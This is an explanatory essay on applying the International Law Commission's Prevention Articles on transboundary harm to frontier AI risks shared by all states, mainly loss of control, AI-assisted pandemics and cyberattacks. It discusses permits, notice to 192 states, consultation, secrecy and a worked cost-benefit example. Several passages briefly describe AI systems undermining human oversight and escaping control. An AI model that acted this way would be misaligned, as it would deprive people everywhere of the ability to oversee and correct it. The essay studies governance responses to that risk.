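# The ILC Prevention Articles and AI risk shared by all states

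## What are the Prevention Articles, and why is some AI risk called global?

The Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities (the Prevention Articles) set out a state's duties to other states when a lawful activity under its control could do significant harm beyond its borders. The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts within the United Nations, adopted the 19 articles in 2001. They best suit activities such as running a chemical works beside a shared river. Most of the duties fall on the state where the activity takes place, called the "state of origin". The states at risk, called the "states likely to be affected", have a right to be told about the activity and to discuss it.

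The ILC is a subsidiary organ of the UN General Assembly that codifies and develops international law. According to Wood, in *Statute of the International Law Commission*, states nominate candidates and the Assembly elects 34 members, who do not represent their governments. The members cannot make law. They can draft a text and recommend that states turn it into a treaty, but states don't have to do so.

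### Where the Articles came from

From 1955 the ILC worked on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts. That work did not cover a state that breaks no rule and takes proper care but still causes significant harm in a neighbouring country. Nuclear power and space flight made this possibility hard to ignore. In 1978 the ILC opened a separate topic on liability for the harmful results of lawful acts.

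Progress was slow. Pemmaraju, who took charge of the topic for the ILC in 1997, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that its members and governments could not agree on whether the state or the company running the plant should pay, or on whether harm to areas outside every state should count. Developing countries, with the Bhopal gas disaster in mind, also questioned why a host state should answer for risks it had no means of knowing. The Bhopal plant was in India, but the US company Union Carbide controlled and managed it.

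In 1997 the ILC split the topic into prevention and compensation, and took up prevention first because its drafting was further along. The ILC addressed compensation in a separate set of principles in 2006. The Articles therefore cover only the period before harm occurs.

States have never made the Articles into a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) commends them to governments again and puts the matter back on the agenda for the session that opens in 2027. The core of the Articles still binds states as the customary duty of prevention, an unwritten rule that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Pemmaraju, admittedly the Articles' own drafter, holds that later rulings have also made the duties to authorize, assess and cooperate part of customary law.

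### What a state has to do, step by step

If a company plans a chemical works a few kilometres from a border, Article 3 sets an aim for the state where it would be built (the state of origin), which is to prevent significant harm across the border or, where that is not fully possible, to minimise the risk. The later articles give the detail, as does the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which prints the ILC's own explanation (the Commentary) under each article.

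Under Article 6, the company needs a permit from the state before it starts the works or makes a major change to existing ones. Plants that were already running when the state took on the Articles need a permit too. If the operator breaks the permit's terms, the state must act and, where necessary, withdraw the permit. Before it decides whether to grant a permit, the state must have an assessment of the possible harm abroad to people, property and the environment (Article 7). The company normally carries out this assessment, but a public or other designated authority must evaluate it, and the state accepts responsibility for the conclusions.

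If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 obliges the state of origin to notify its neighbour and share the technical information behind the finding. It must then delay its decision until the neighbour replies, for up to six months. Either state can ask for consultations on preventive measures (Article 9). The two states must then look for a fair balance, weighing the size of the risk and the means of reducing it, and comparing the value of the works to the state of origin with the harm it could do to the neighbour. Once the works is running, the states must keep exchanging information (Article 12). They also have a general duty to cooperate in good faith at every stage.

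The scheme depends heavily on the permit, because a state that cannot refuse or suspend an activity has little to offer its neighbours in a consultation.

### Due diligence

Article 3 requires due diligence from the state of origin, meaning the effort one would expect of a good government, in proportion to the risk. The International Law Commission judges a state by its conduct, so a state that made this effort has complied with Article 3 even if the works exploded anyway.

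When a private firm runs the activity, the state is responsible for regulating the firm and enforcing the rules, but it need not take part in operations. After the Sandoz chemical accident polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence by not regulating its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

The Commentary traces the required level of effort to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States complained that Britain had let a shipyard build a warship for the Confederacy. Britain proposed a standard based on the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States wanted diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter, and the tribunal leaned towards the American standard. A government therefore could not use its own weak laws as an excuse, since it might have a duty to amend them.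 The ILC adopted the idea of proportion, so an activity that could end in disaster calls for much stricter policies and much more vigorous enforcement than an ordinary one. Rich states with developed institutions are held to a higher standard than poor ones, though every government must exercise a minimum of vigilance.

Precautions that were once reasonable may later fall short of the standard, so a state has to keep up with technical and scientific change. It has to look for dangerous activities on its territory as well as deal with those it knows about. It may have to act without full scientific certainty if the damage could be serious or irreversible. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, which Pemmaraju describes. It said that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. But a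 state is not responsible for harm that it neither knew of nor should have known of.

### What counts as a risk

The Articles apply only to activities that carry a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". To be significant, harm must be more than detectable and must be measurable by factual standards, but it need not be serious. The International Law Commission treats risk as the combined effect of how probable an accident is and how much damage it would do. The definition in Article 2(a) therefore covers both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". It excludes a very low probability of harm that is merely significant, because without some such cut-off the duties would apply to almost everything a state permits.

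The text sets no minimum probability for disasters, so whether a one-in-a-million chance would be enough is a matter of interpretation.

Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer saw, or ought to have seen, at the time, regardless of what the operator believes. An activity can also come under the Articles after it has begun. The Commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new scientific knowledge about a structure or its materials can also bring an activity under the Articles. By the same reasoning, an AI model that seemed harmless on release could come under the Articles once researchers discovered what it can do.

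### Three AI risks that could reach every state

The Articles and the Commentary do not mention artificial intelligence, so applying them to AI means reasoning from their wording. The relevant activity is training and running frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the harm from these models is local. For example, bad medical advice from a chatbot hurts the person who follows it. A risk is global, or globally shared, when the harm could reach every state, including the one where the developer built the system. The usual examples are loss of control over an AI system, AI-assisted pandemics and large cyberattacks.

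The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. Using evidence from before December 2025, the report found early signs of these capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. A system outside anyone's control need not stay within the country that built it.

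They sum up loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This is close to Article 2(a), but an uncertain probability need not be a low one. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the difference should not matter, because states must regulate against extinction from AI even if nobody can estimate its probability, so long as it is not zero. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, though they concede that the principle's exact legal contours are still debated.

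The Articles may lead to a similar result more directly, because their test is only what a properly informed observer would recognise as possible. The *International AI Safety Report* had over 100 contributing experts, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. A government would struggle to claim that it was unaware of the danger. It could still argue, as sceptics do, that a properly informed observer would see no real possibility of disaster, and the wording of Article 2 does not settle that dispute.

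An AI model could contribute to a pandemic by helping someone design or produce a pathogen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports an international expert consensus that frontier AI is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. How much this raises the actual danger is uncertain, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and few studies have measured AI's effect on real weapons development. It is much clearer that the harm could be global, since a contagious disease can spread from wherever someone releases it.

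*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes, lists cyberattacks first. Attackers could use advanced models to attack critical infrastructure or probe nuclear command systems, and hostile states have already used frontier models to automate attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Cyberattacks are the weakest of the three cases for the word "global", because an attacker can target a single country. But countries run much of the same software, and an attack that spreads by itself through a common flaw would be hard to confine to one of them.

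If frontier AI does carry risks of this kind, Article 6 would require a permit before a developer goes ahead. According to GCSP, the US executive order of June 2026 provides only for a voluntary framework, in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly rejects mandatory licensing.

A government could add the permit, but geography is a harder problem. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, one of the precedents behind the Articles, fumes from a smelter in Canada caused damage in the US state of Washington, so it was clear which country was the source and which was the victim. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that cross-border harm is inherent in AI because of its supply chains, global deployment and shared data infrastructure, and that liability rules tied to territory are increasingly inadequate for it. Tran is writing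 about compensation after harm has occurred, but the Articles are also based on territory.

Three features of the Articles cause the difficulty. First, they assume that the state of origin is distinct from the states likely to be affected. Second, they do not cover the global commons, the areas and systems outside every state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas and the climate system. Pemmaraju writes that the commons and climate change "require treatment on a different basis". The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, recalled the Articles in a resolution alongside the ILC's later guidelines on the atmosphere, which do cover global concerns. Third, the states likely to be affected have no right of consent, so the state of origin may proceed if consultations fail. Article 1 also requires that the harm arise through the activity's physical consequences,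 and this separate condition is assumed to be met below.

The ICJ addressed a risk with a similar structure in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change (the 2025 climate opinion). For AI, the question is how far rules made for a hazardous plant and its neighbours can work when several states, perhaps many, could cause the harm and every state is exposed to it.

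## How do the Articles separate the state of origin from the affected states?

A state's duties under the Prevention Articles depend on whether it is the state of origin or a state likely to be affected, terms defined in Article 2. The state of origin is the state in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, someone plans or carries out the hazardous activity (Article 2(d)). A state likely to be affected faces a risk of significant harm in its territory or in another place under its jurisdiction or control, such as one of its ships on the high seas (Article 2(e)). Together they are the "States concerned" (Article 2(f)). Under Article 2(c), harm is transboundary only if it occurs in a state "other than the State of origin".

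In the Commentary, the International Law Commission admits that it cannot forecast every form of transboundary harm, but it wants to be able to "clearly distinguish" the state that has the activity under its control from the state that suffers the harm. Most of the later articles depend on this distinction, because without it nobody could tell which state had failed in its duty. The state of origin has to issue the permit, obtain the assessment and send the notice, while the affected state receives the notice and may reply.

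A state is a state of origin or an affected state only in relation to a particular activity. If two neighbouring states each have a chemical works, each is the state of origin for its own works and is likely to be affected by the other's. The definitions still work because there are two activities, each with its own set of duties.

The Articles do not cover activities that could harm only the population of the state of origin. If an AI model could cause a disaster in every country, the Articles would cover the harm to all the other countries, but people living where the developer built the model would have to rely mainly on their own country's law.

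### How many affected states the ILC expected

Several remarks in the Commentary suggest that the ILC had a small group of states in mind. The duty to cooperate in Article 4, which includes seeking help from a competent international organisation where necessary, binds only the states concerned. The ILC encourages other states to help if they can but does not legally oblige them to, so it evidently expected that some states would be neither the state of origin nor affected. It also says that the affected state should take part in prevention because it may know best which of its border zones are most exposed. On the exchange of information under Article 12, the ILC writes that the activities "are most likely to involve a few States", which can deal with each other directly.

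These remarks record an expectation, but the articles themselves do not limit the number of states. Article 2(c) applies "whether or not the States concerned share a common border". Article 2(e) refers to "the State or States" at risk, whereas the definition in the International Law Commission's first full draft (1998) was singular. If a state of origin discovers further states at risk after granting the permit, it must notify them too. The passage about "a few States" also covers cases where information might affect a large number of states, which may then exchange it through an international organisation.

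The ILC foresaw that more than one state might have jurisdiction over the same activity. Each must then comply with the Articles, jointly where appropriate. The 1998 commentary gives the example of shipping, where a coastal state and the state whose flag a ship flies can both have some authority over it. When claims to jurisdiction compete, territorial jurisdiction normally prevails. If a foreign company trains a model in a data centre in state A, A is the state of origin. The state of origin would be harder to identify if the training ran across data centres in several countries.

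In the shipping example, however, the states share authority over a single activity. The ILC recognised that states affect each other through lawful activities at home, and regarded these mutual impacts as tolerable below the level of significant harm. But the Commentary contains no example of several states each running a separate project that could cause the same disaster.

A risk shared by all states usefully widens the reach of Article 4, because every state then has a duty to cooperate in preventing harm. Suppose that state B makes the chips for a data centre in state A. If B had instead supplied equipment for a chemical works on a distant river, it would have no duty to cooperate in preventing a spill. But if the AI risk extends to every country, B is itself likely to be affected, so Article 4 obliges it to cooperate with A. This duty is much looser than A's duty of due diligence.

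### The model of one smelter and two governments

The idea of two separate sides comes from disputes between neighbours. Brunnée (2020) explains in *International Environmental Law and Climate Change* that the duty to prevent harm grew out of every sovereign state's right to use its territory as it likes and its right to be free from interference by other states. These rights conflict between neighbours, and the duty limits the first to protect the second.

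*Trail Smelter*, which the ILC cites in support of both the general duty of prevention and the permit requirement, was a dispute between a state of origin, Canada, and an affected state, the United States. The award, published in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), describes a zinc and lead smelter on the Columbia River in British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage done in Washington before 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal to deal with any later damage.

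The Trail Smelter tribunal described a controversy "between two Governments", with damage in the United States and its alleged source in Canada. Its members inspected the smelter and toured the valley. Automatic instruments measured sulphur dioxide on both sides of the border, and the evidence covered an area extending roughly forty miles south of it. The tribunal concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran it.

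Brunnée points out that proof was relatively easy in this case because the smelter was the only major source of air pollution in the area. The cause of an AI disaster might be harder to prove. But the Prevention Articles require less proof than the tribunal did. The United States complained of damage that had already happened, so it had to prove the cause. Under Article 8, a state is entitled to notice as soon as an assessment indicates a risk, and at that stage a planned training run in a single country is about as easy to locate as a smelter.

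### One training run and 192 notices

Suppose that a company plans to train a frontier model in state A, and that A decides to follow the Articles even though no treaty obliges it to. The assessment that A requires under Article 7 finds a low probability that people would lose control of the model, with disastrous results that could occur anywhere in the world. A is the state of origin, and the other 192 members of the United Nations are all states likely to be affected.

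A can skip the difficult step of identifying which states are in danger, because every other state is. With a chemical works, it would have to study winds and currents to find out. A must then send each state a notice with the technical information behind it. According to the International Law Commission (ILC), this includes the analysis that A used to judge the risk as well as the raw data, and A must also pass on relevant data that become available later. States can choose how to notify each other, though the ILC assumes that they will normally use diplomatic channels. A could send the same file to 192 governments, and a single assessment could cover them all if loss of control would threaten them in much the same way.

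It is less certain that A would reach this point. One objection in the International Law Commission's (2000) debate on a late draft was that the duty to notify arises only if the state's own assessment finds a significant risk. A state might then assess the activity less thoroughly to avoid the further obligations that a finding brings. The objection is stronger for a global risk, because the finding would give A obligations to 192 states at once. A state that receives no notice can request one under Article 11, but it must give documented reasons for believing it is in danger, which could be difficult without AI specialists or access to the developer.

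#### The six-month wait

The six-month limit on A's wait for replies was added to the draft in 2000. Before that, the draft required only a reply within a reasonable time.

All 192 states would have the same six months to reply, so together they could not delay A for longer than a single neighbour could. But a single neighbour might reply within a few weeks. With 192 governments, A would normally have to wait the full six months, because at least one of them is likely to take that long or never reply.

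Six months is a long time in this industry, about six times the 30 days of access to a model under the voluntary US framework of June 2026. A developer that finished a new model every two months would finish two more during the first model's wait and a third as it ended. If each model needed its own notice and wait, the developer would always have several models waiting.

The wording of Article 6 allows a less rigid arrangement. An activity with a permit needs a new one only for a "major change", which the ILC describes as one that may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. The ILC's examples include additional production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. State A could therefore notify the other states of a whole training programme, with stated limits on computing power and capabilities, and grant one permit for it. A model within those limits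 would not need another notice, but a much more capable one probably would.

A could also send the notice early, while the company was still building the data centre. The six months would then delay the developer little, if at all. But the assessment would have to come before anyone could test the model, so the other states would be replying to a forecast. A would have to send them the test results later, and a bad result might require a new decision on the permit.

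Six months might be too short for many of the 192 governments. The ILC thought it would generally be enough time for a state to evaluate the data and reach its own conclusion. That is plausible for a chemical plant, since many governments have officials who understand such plants. Far fewer have people who could check a developer's tests for loss of control.

#### Informing the public

Under Article 13, the states concerned must tell the public likely to be affected about the activity, the risk and the possible harm, and must find out their views. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) proposed limiting this duty to a state's "own public". The final version includes people in other countries, so for an AI risk shared by all states, the relevant public is the world's population.

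The duty is less absurd than it sounds, because states choose the appropriate means of meeting it. If A cannot reach people abroad directly, it may go through their governments. Each notified government also has to inform its own public before it replies to A, which uses up part of the six months. A could meet much of its share of the duty by publishing a risk report in several languages and accepting comments from anywhere. It would have to ascertain people's views, but Article 13 does not give them a vote. Some governments would probably pass on very little, and A could only respond by publishing the material itself.

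#### What the state of origin may keep secret

Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The ILC intended this exception to be narrow. The state of origin must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm.

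The exception could become very wide for frontier AI. A developer's training methods are trade secrets, and so are the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Some test results are dangerous to disclose, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be useful to an attacker.

State A would have better reasons to withhold information about a risk to every state than about a risk to one. It might share sensitive results in confidence with one friendly neighbour, but it could hardly expect 192 governments, some of which might be its rivals, to keep them secret. Article 14 provides no independent check on whether a secret is vital, and the ILC acknowledges that the arrangement depends on good faith.

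#### After the permit

Article 12 sets no timetable for exchanging information once training begins, but the information must arrive early enough for states to act on it. The duty can continue after an activity ends if the activity leaves behind something that needs monitoring, and the ILC gives nuclear waste as an example. By analogy, a training run leaves behind a model that may remain dangerous for as long as someone has a copy of the weights.

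In an emergency, Article 17 obliges A to warn the affected states without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to give them all the relevant information available. The emergency must be sudden but need not be wholly unexpected. Of A's duties, this one probably adapts best to 192 recipients, since an electronic warning can go to all of them at once. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the ILC cites as a similar rule, lists what a warning should contain, including the time and place of the accident, its cause, its likely development and the protective measures taken or planned. Most of these items would make sense for an AI system that had escaped control.

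Secrecy is also less of an obstacle at this stage. The wording of Article 14 is general, but the Commentary describes it as an exception to the duties in Articles 8, 12 and 13, and does not mention Article 17. On that reading, A could not delay a warning or leave out details to protect a developer's trade secrets. A cyberattack through a common software flaw would be a harder case, because a warning that described the flaw to 192 governments might also reach other attackers before anyone had repaired it.

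### What is impossible and what is only cumbersome

Most of these difficulties are administrative. State A can send 192 notices, wait six months and publish a report worldwide. Any of the 192 states could also request consultations. Holding that many separate talks would be unworkable, but Article 9 does not rule out a joint meeting. A central body that received each file once and passed it on would reduce the work further. Article 14 is a more serious weakness, because a notice can reach every state on time and still contain too little for any of them to judge the risk.

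Solutions based on distance do not work for a risk that all states share. The Commentary mentions closeness to the border as one sign that an activity may come under the Articles. When states seek a fair balance of interests, they must consider, among other factors, whether the company could carry out the activity elsewhere (Article 10(e)). A chemical works can move away from a river, but if a model could endanger every country, training it farther away would not make any of them safer. Moving the project to another country would change the state of origin and might bring the project under better supervision, but all the other states would still be exposed.

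### When the notified states run similar projects

In the example so far, only A is training a frontier model. Suppose that B and C each start a similar project. Each state is then the state of origin for its own project and a state likely to be affected by the other two. B keeps its right to a notice from A even though it is taking the same risk itself, because Article 2(e) depends only on whether B is in danger.

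There would be much more paperwork. Three projects would require 576 notices. If each project needed a new permit every two months, there would be 3,456 notices a year, and a government with no project of its own would have to evaluate 18 technical files a year. Evaluating that many is still possible, at least for a government with competent staff or help from an international organisation.

More basically, A's decision would no longer determine how much danger the other states were in. In *Trail Smelter*, controlling the fumes from one plant was enough to protect the farms in Washington, and the tribunal found no damage there between October 1937 and October 1940. But if A refuses a permit, B's and C's models can still cause a disaster in every country, including A. Article 7 requires an assessment of the harm from "that activity", so each of the three states would examine its own project.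 None would have to assess the combined risk or whether competition between the projects was making all of them less safe.

B's own conduct would also weaken its arguments. A fair balance of interests takes into account the standards that the affected state applies to the same or comparable activities (Article 10(f)). If B lets its developers train models without a permit, A can answer B's complaints by pointing out that B allows the same thing.

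The *Trail Smelter* award itself contains a precedent for this kind of reply. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air pollution, so it relied on US Supreme Court rulings in disputes between American states. In one case, Missouri had tried to stop Illinois from polluting a river that flows into the Mississippi. The court refused to intervene. According to the award, the court found that the practice was general along the Mississippi and that Missouri followed it too.

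Careless states still have duties to each other. Article 10 gives no factor priority over the rest, and it also refers to the standards in comparable regional or international practice. The International Law Commission thought that comparing standards would be particularly relevant where states had none of their own or wanted to improve the ones they had. Article 3 would still require due diligence from A, and A's reply to B would not work against a state that regulated its own developers strictly.

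As rivals, B and C would be running systems similar to A's, so they could learn more from A's test results and accidents than other states could, and A could learn from theirs. The ILC expects an affected state to pass on any information it has that would help to prevent harm. But B and C would also learn from a notice what A was building and roughly when it would be ready. If A waited six months and they did not, A's developers would fall behind. A's government would therefore have an obvious reason to classify the project, send a vague notice or avoid finding a significant risk.

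The other 190 states would not have this conflict of interest. They would receive notices but have none to send, so for them the distinction between the state of origin and the states likely to be affected would be as clear as it is when harm crosses a single border.

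## Can the state of origin go ahead without the other states' consent?

Article 9 of the Prevention Articles allows State A to go ahead without the other states' consent. State A must consult any of the other 192 governments that asks, but it may still grant the permit if the talks fail. The ILC chose this rule deliberately, drawing on a 1957 arbitration about a lake in the Pyrenees.

### What Article 9 requires

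Paragraph 1 obliges the states concerned to consult whenever one of them asks, and to agree at the outset on a reasonable time frame. A state can ask before A grants the permit or once the activity is running, and according to the International Law Commission it may do so just to clear up an ambiguity in a notice. In the talks, states should look first for preventive measures that would remove the risk and, failing that, for ones that would reduce it. For a training run these might be a ceiling on computing power, safety tests at fixed stages or better protection against theft of the weights. The paragraph has no fallback if the states cannot agree on a time frame, so with 192 governments entitled to take part, the talks could stall over the timetable.

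Under paragraph 2, the states must seek a solution based on an "equitable balance of interests", using the factors in Article 10. Under paragraph 3, if they reach no agreement and A decides to authorize the activity anyway, A must still take the other states' interests into account, and those states keep whatever rights they have.

The Commentary presents this as a compromise, because the activities are lawful and usually matter to the economy of the state of origin, but starting them without consultation and precautions would be unfair to other states. The ILC also worried that an affected state could make the talks fail in bad faith. If the state of origin could not then proceed, each affected state would in effect have a veto.

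### The Lake Lanoux arbitration

Lake Lanoux lies on the French side of the Pyrenees. Its water runs into the River Carol, which crosses into Spain and feeds a canal belonging to the town of Puigcerdà. France wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and send the water towards another river, the Ariège, to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the same quantity of water to the Carol above the canal. Spain argued that both an 1866 border treaty and general international law barred France from starting without Spanish agreement.

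In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), a five-member arbitral tribunal rejected the argument that one state needed the other's agreement to go ahead. It reasoned that a duty to obtain agreement matters most when the two states cannot agree, and that in that case the duty lets one state block the other from exercising authority over its own territory. The tribunal would accept such a restriction on sovereignty only if there was clear and convincing evidence for it, and it found none. The first draft of a 1923 convention on hydraulic power had made agreement between states compulsory, but the final version did not. The tribunal did hold that states had a duty to negotiate seriously.

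France's concessions helped its case. It first offered only compensation for the diverted water. By 1954 it was offering to return all the water, and in 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation and keep a reserve for very dry years. Spain replied that it could not accept any diversion, so there was no point in discussing quantities.

The Lake Lanoux award is a weak precedent for a catastrophic risk. The case was about whether France could build an ordinary hydroelectric scheme. Spain would not have lost any water, nobody alleged that the works would pollute the river, and the arbitrators noted that Spain had not clearly claimed an abnormal risk. The ILC nevertheless applied the rule against a veto to every activity the Articles cover, including those with a low probability of causing disaster.

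Spain feared that the works would enable France to cut off the water deliberately. The Arbitral Tribunal replied that technology had given people many instruments they could use to break their promises, and that states had so far been free to possess such instruments without permission from the states they might threaten. By that reasoning, A would not need its rivals' permission to build a model that it could use for cyberattacks. The Tribunal also thought France was unlikely to misuse the dam, because doing so would dry out French farms along the same river and expose France to reprisals. A state that trains a dangerous model also endangers itself, but that is reassuring only if it would bear a large enough share of the loss.

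### What still binds a state that proceeds

Before going ahead, A must negotiate in good faith. The Commentary quotes the ICJ's view that negotiations are not meaningful when a party insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it. The arbitrators in *Lake Lanoux* said a state could face legal consequences, for example, for breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delay or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals. If A had already promised its developer a permit and merely filed the other governments' replies, it would be in breach even though those governments had no veto.

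A also has to take the other states' interests into account in the decision itself. A applies this duty to itself, which the International Law Commission calls "self-regulation". The arbitrators described a similar duty in more detail. In their view, an upstream state had to satisfy the other side's interests as far as it could while still pursuing its own. It also had to give those interests a reasonable place in the final scheme, even if the talks had ended because the other side refused to compromise. For A, this would mean adopting the cheap precautions that other states had asked for, even if those states still opposed the project.

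Due diligence under Article 3 still applies, both when A decides whether to authorize the activity and for as long as the activity lasts. Governments had asked whether seeking a balance of interests would weaken this duty. In the International Law Commission's 2000 debate, Pemmaraju answered that the balance defines the duty in a way both sides can accept and does not reduce it. Since the required effort grows with the risk, one could argue that due diligence requires refusing the permit if the danger is large enough. No article expressly provides for this, and A could reply that Article 9(3) allows it to authorize the activity after talks fail.

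Finally, the affected states keep their rights. A state that took part in the consultations can still claim later that some other rule prohibits the activity. If A failed in its duty of prevention, it could be responsible for that failure, although the activity itself would not become unlawful. The arbitrators warned that a state that acts while a dispute is unresolved risks a later finding that it exceeded its rights.

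These rights do little to stop a project in time. Under Article 19, if the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, any of them can insist on a fact-finding commission. A must consider the commission's report in good faith but need not follow it. Article 19 does not oblige A to halt the activity in the meantime, so a developer could finish training a model before the commission has met.

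### Suspension during the talks

Only Article 11(3) may allow another state to have a running activity stopped, and only temporarily. It applies when a state that was not notified has requested notification. If A still sees no duty to notify and the other state is not satisfied, the two must consult. During the consultations A must, on request, introduce feasible measures to minimise the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity "for a reasonable period". Because A may have to stop work, the ILC expects the other state to have a serious and substantiated belief that it is at risk, rather than a vague fear.

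An earlier draft suggested a six-month suspension. The version the International Law Commission debated in 2000 changed this to a reasonable period and put the clause in the general article on consultations. In the final text, the clause appears only in Article 11, so a state that received a proper notice cannot rely on it. This gives A a reason to send notices. If A notifies all 192 states, it may have to wait up to six months before deciding on the permit, but it avoids requests under Article 11(3) once training has begun.

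If A notified nobody, twelve states could apply one after another, each obtain a month's suspension, and together delay A by a year. A could object that a further pause was no longer reasonable, but Article 11 does not appoint anyone to decide whether it was. The timing of a request also matters more for AI than for a factory. A developer can halt a training run, but a suspension cannot recover weights it has already published.

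### A hypothetical project that benefits A and harms the world

Suppose A's project would bring benefits worth 100 to A and 50 to the other states combined. It also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cause the world a loss of 20,000, of which A would bear a fifth, or 4,000. The figures are invented, but they show how a government could respect Article 9 and still make a decision that is bad for the world.

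| | Gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| The other 192 states | 50 | 160 | −110 |
| The world | 150 | 200 | −50 |

A expects to gain more than it loses, so it proceeds. It need not be reckless or dishonest, because it has calculated its own risk correctly. On these figures, A would go ahead at any probability of disaster below 2.5%, but the world benefits only if the probability is below 0.75%. At a probability of 1%, stopping would be in A's own interest only if A bore more than half of the worldwide loss.

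Consultations could improve the result. Suppose a safeguard costs 30 and halves the risk. It would reduce A's expected loss by only 20, so A would not pay for it out of self-interest. But it would also reduce the other states' expected loss by 80, turning the world's net loss of 50 into a net gain of 20. The other states could offer to pay part of the cost. Alternatively, due diligence might require A to pay all of it, which would leave A with a net gain of 50. The other states would still expect to lose 30, so they would have grounds to object even to the safer project.

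Real governments would also disagree about the probability. If A's experts put the chance of disaster at 0.5% instead of 1%, they would conclude that the original project benefited the world by 50. A could hold that view in good faith, because the risk of loss of control is so uncertain.

### The balance of interests when other states also have a stake in AI

The six factors in Article 10 are meant to help states compare costs and benefits during consultations. The list is open, so states may weigh other factors too.

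#### When the affected states also gain

Under Article 10(b), the states concerned weigh the activity's advantages for the state of origin against the potential harm to the affected state. In the example, they would compare A's gain of 100 with the others' expected loss of 160. The literal wording leaves out the 50 that the other states would gain, but the states concerned could still count it because Article 10 requires them to consider all relevant circumstances. The International Law Commission's 1996 draft listed the affected state's share in the benefit, but only as a factor in negotiating compensation after harm had occurred.

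The omission hardly matters for a chemical works on a border, since the neighbour may gain nothing from it, but it could matter a great deal for AI, because a model that helps to find new medicines can benefit people in every country. The gains might be very uneven, though, and a state whose people cannot afford the model, or whose government is barred from using it, takes the same risk for much less benefit. That state would have a good reason to reject a calculation based on the world's average gain.

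Under Article 10(a), states weigh the degree of risk against the means of preventing or repairing the harm, and Article 10(c) applies the same test to environmental harm. The affected state's gains from AI do not change either test.

#### When the affected states build AI too

Article 10(d) concerns how willing each side is to contribute to the costs of prevention. The International Law Commission starts from the principle that the operator or the state of origin pays. It expects an affected state to contribute mainly when that state wants more protection than the state of origin has to provide. A state with its own frontier developers has another reason to contribute, because it could use the resulting safety methods at home.

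A drawback of Article 10(f) is that it weakens the objections of a state that regulates its own developers loosely. Regional or international practice also counts under the article, and would normally provide an outside standard. But for frontier AI, the states with relevant practice are mostly those that host developers, which have a commercial reason to keep the standard low. A state without a frontier industry could be much stricter, but it would have no practice of its own to point to.

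#### When another state could host the project

Under Article 10(e), states consider whether the activity is economically viable given the costs of prevention, and whether the operator could carry it out elsewhere or by other means, or replace it with something safer. Moving the work does not reduce an AI risk that all states share, but state A can still use this factor to argue for the permit. If state B would host the project instead, A would lose the project's benefits by refusing the permit, and the risk would remain.

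In the hypothetical case, suppose B is less careful and a project there has a 2% chance of disaster. The world's expected loss rises to 400 and its overall balance falls to −250. If A refuses, the project may move to B or not happen at all. Refusal is better for the world only if the chance of a move is below one in five.

The argument that the project would otherwise move to another state is a serious reason to proceed, but it is easy to abuse. State A can make this argument about state B while B makes it about A, and both then issue permits that neither would have issued alone. B might lack the electricity, chips or staff for the project. A government acting in good faith should therefore give evidence that the project would really move. The 1996 draft required states to ensure that their preventive measures did not simply transfer a risk from one area to another. The final text has no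 separate article requiring this.

Article 10(e)'s reference to alternatives may be more useful than its reference to location. The ILC has in mind cases where another activity could produce similar results with less risk. If A wants better drug discovery, for example, a model trained only for that purpose might provide much of the benefit without the general abilities that make loss of control possible. Such a model could carry biological risks, so A would have to assess it separately.

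### Could anyone repair the harm afterwards?

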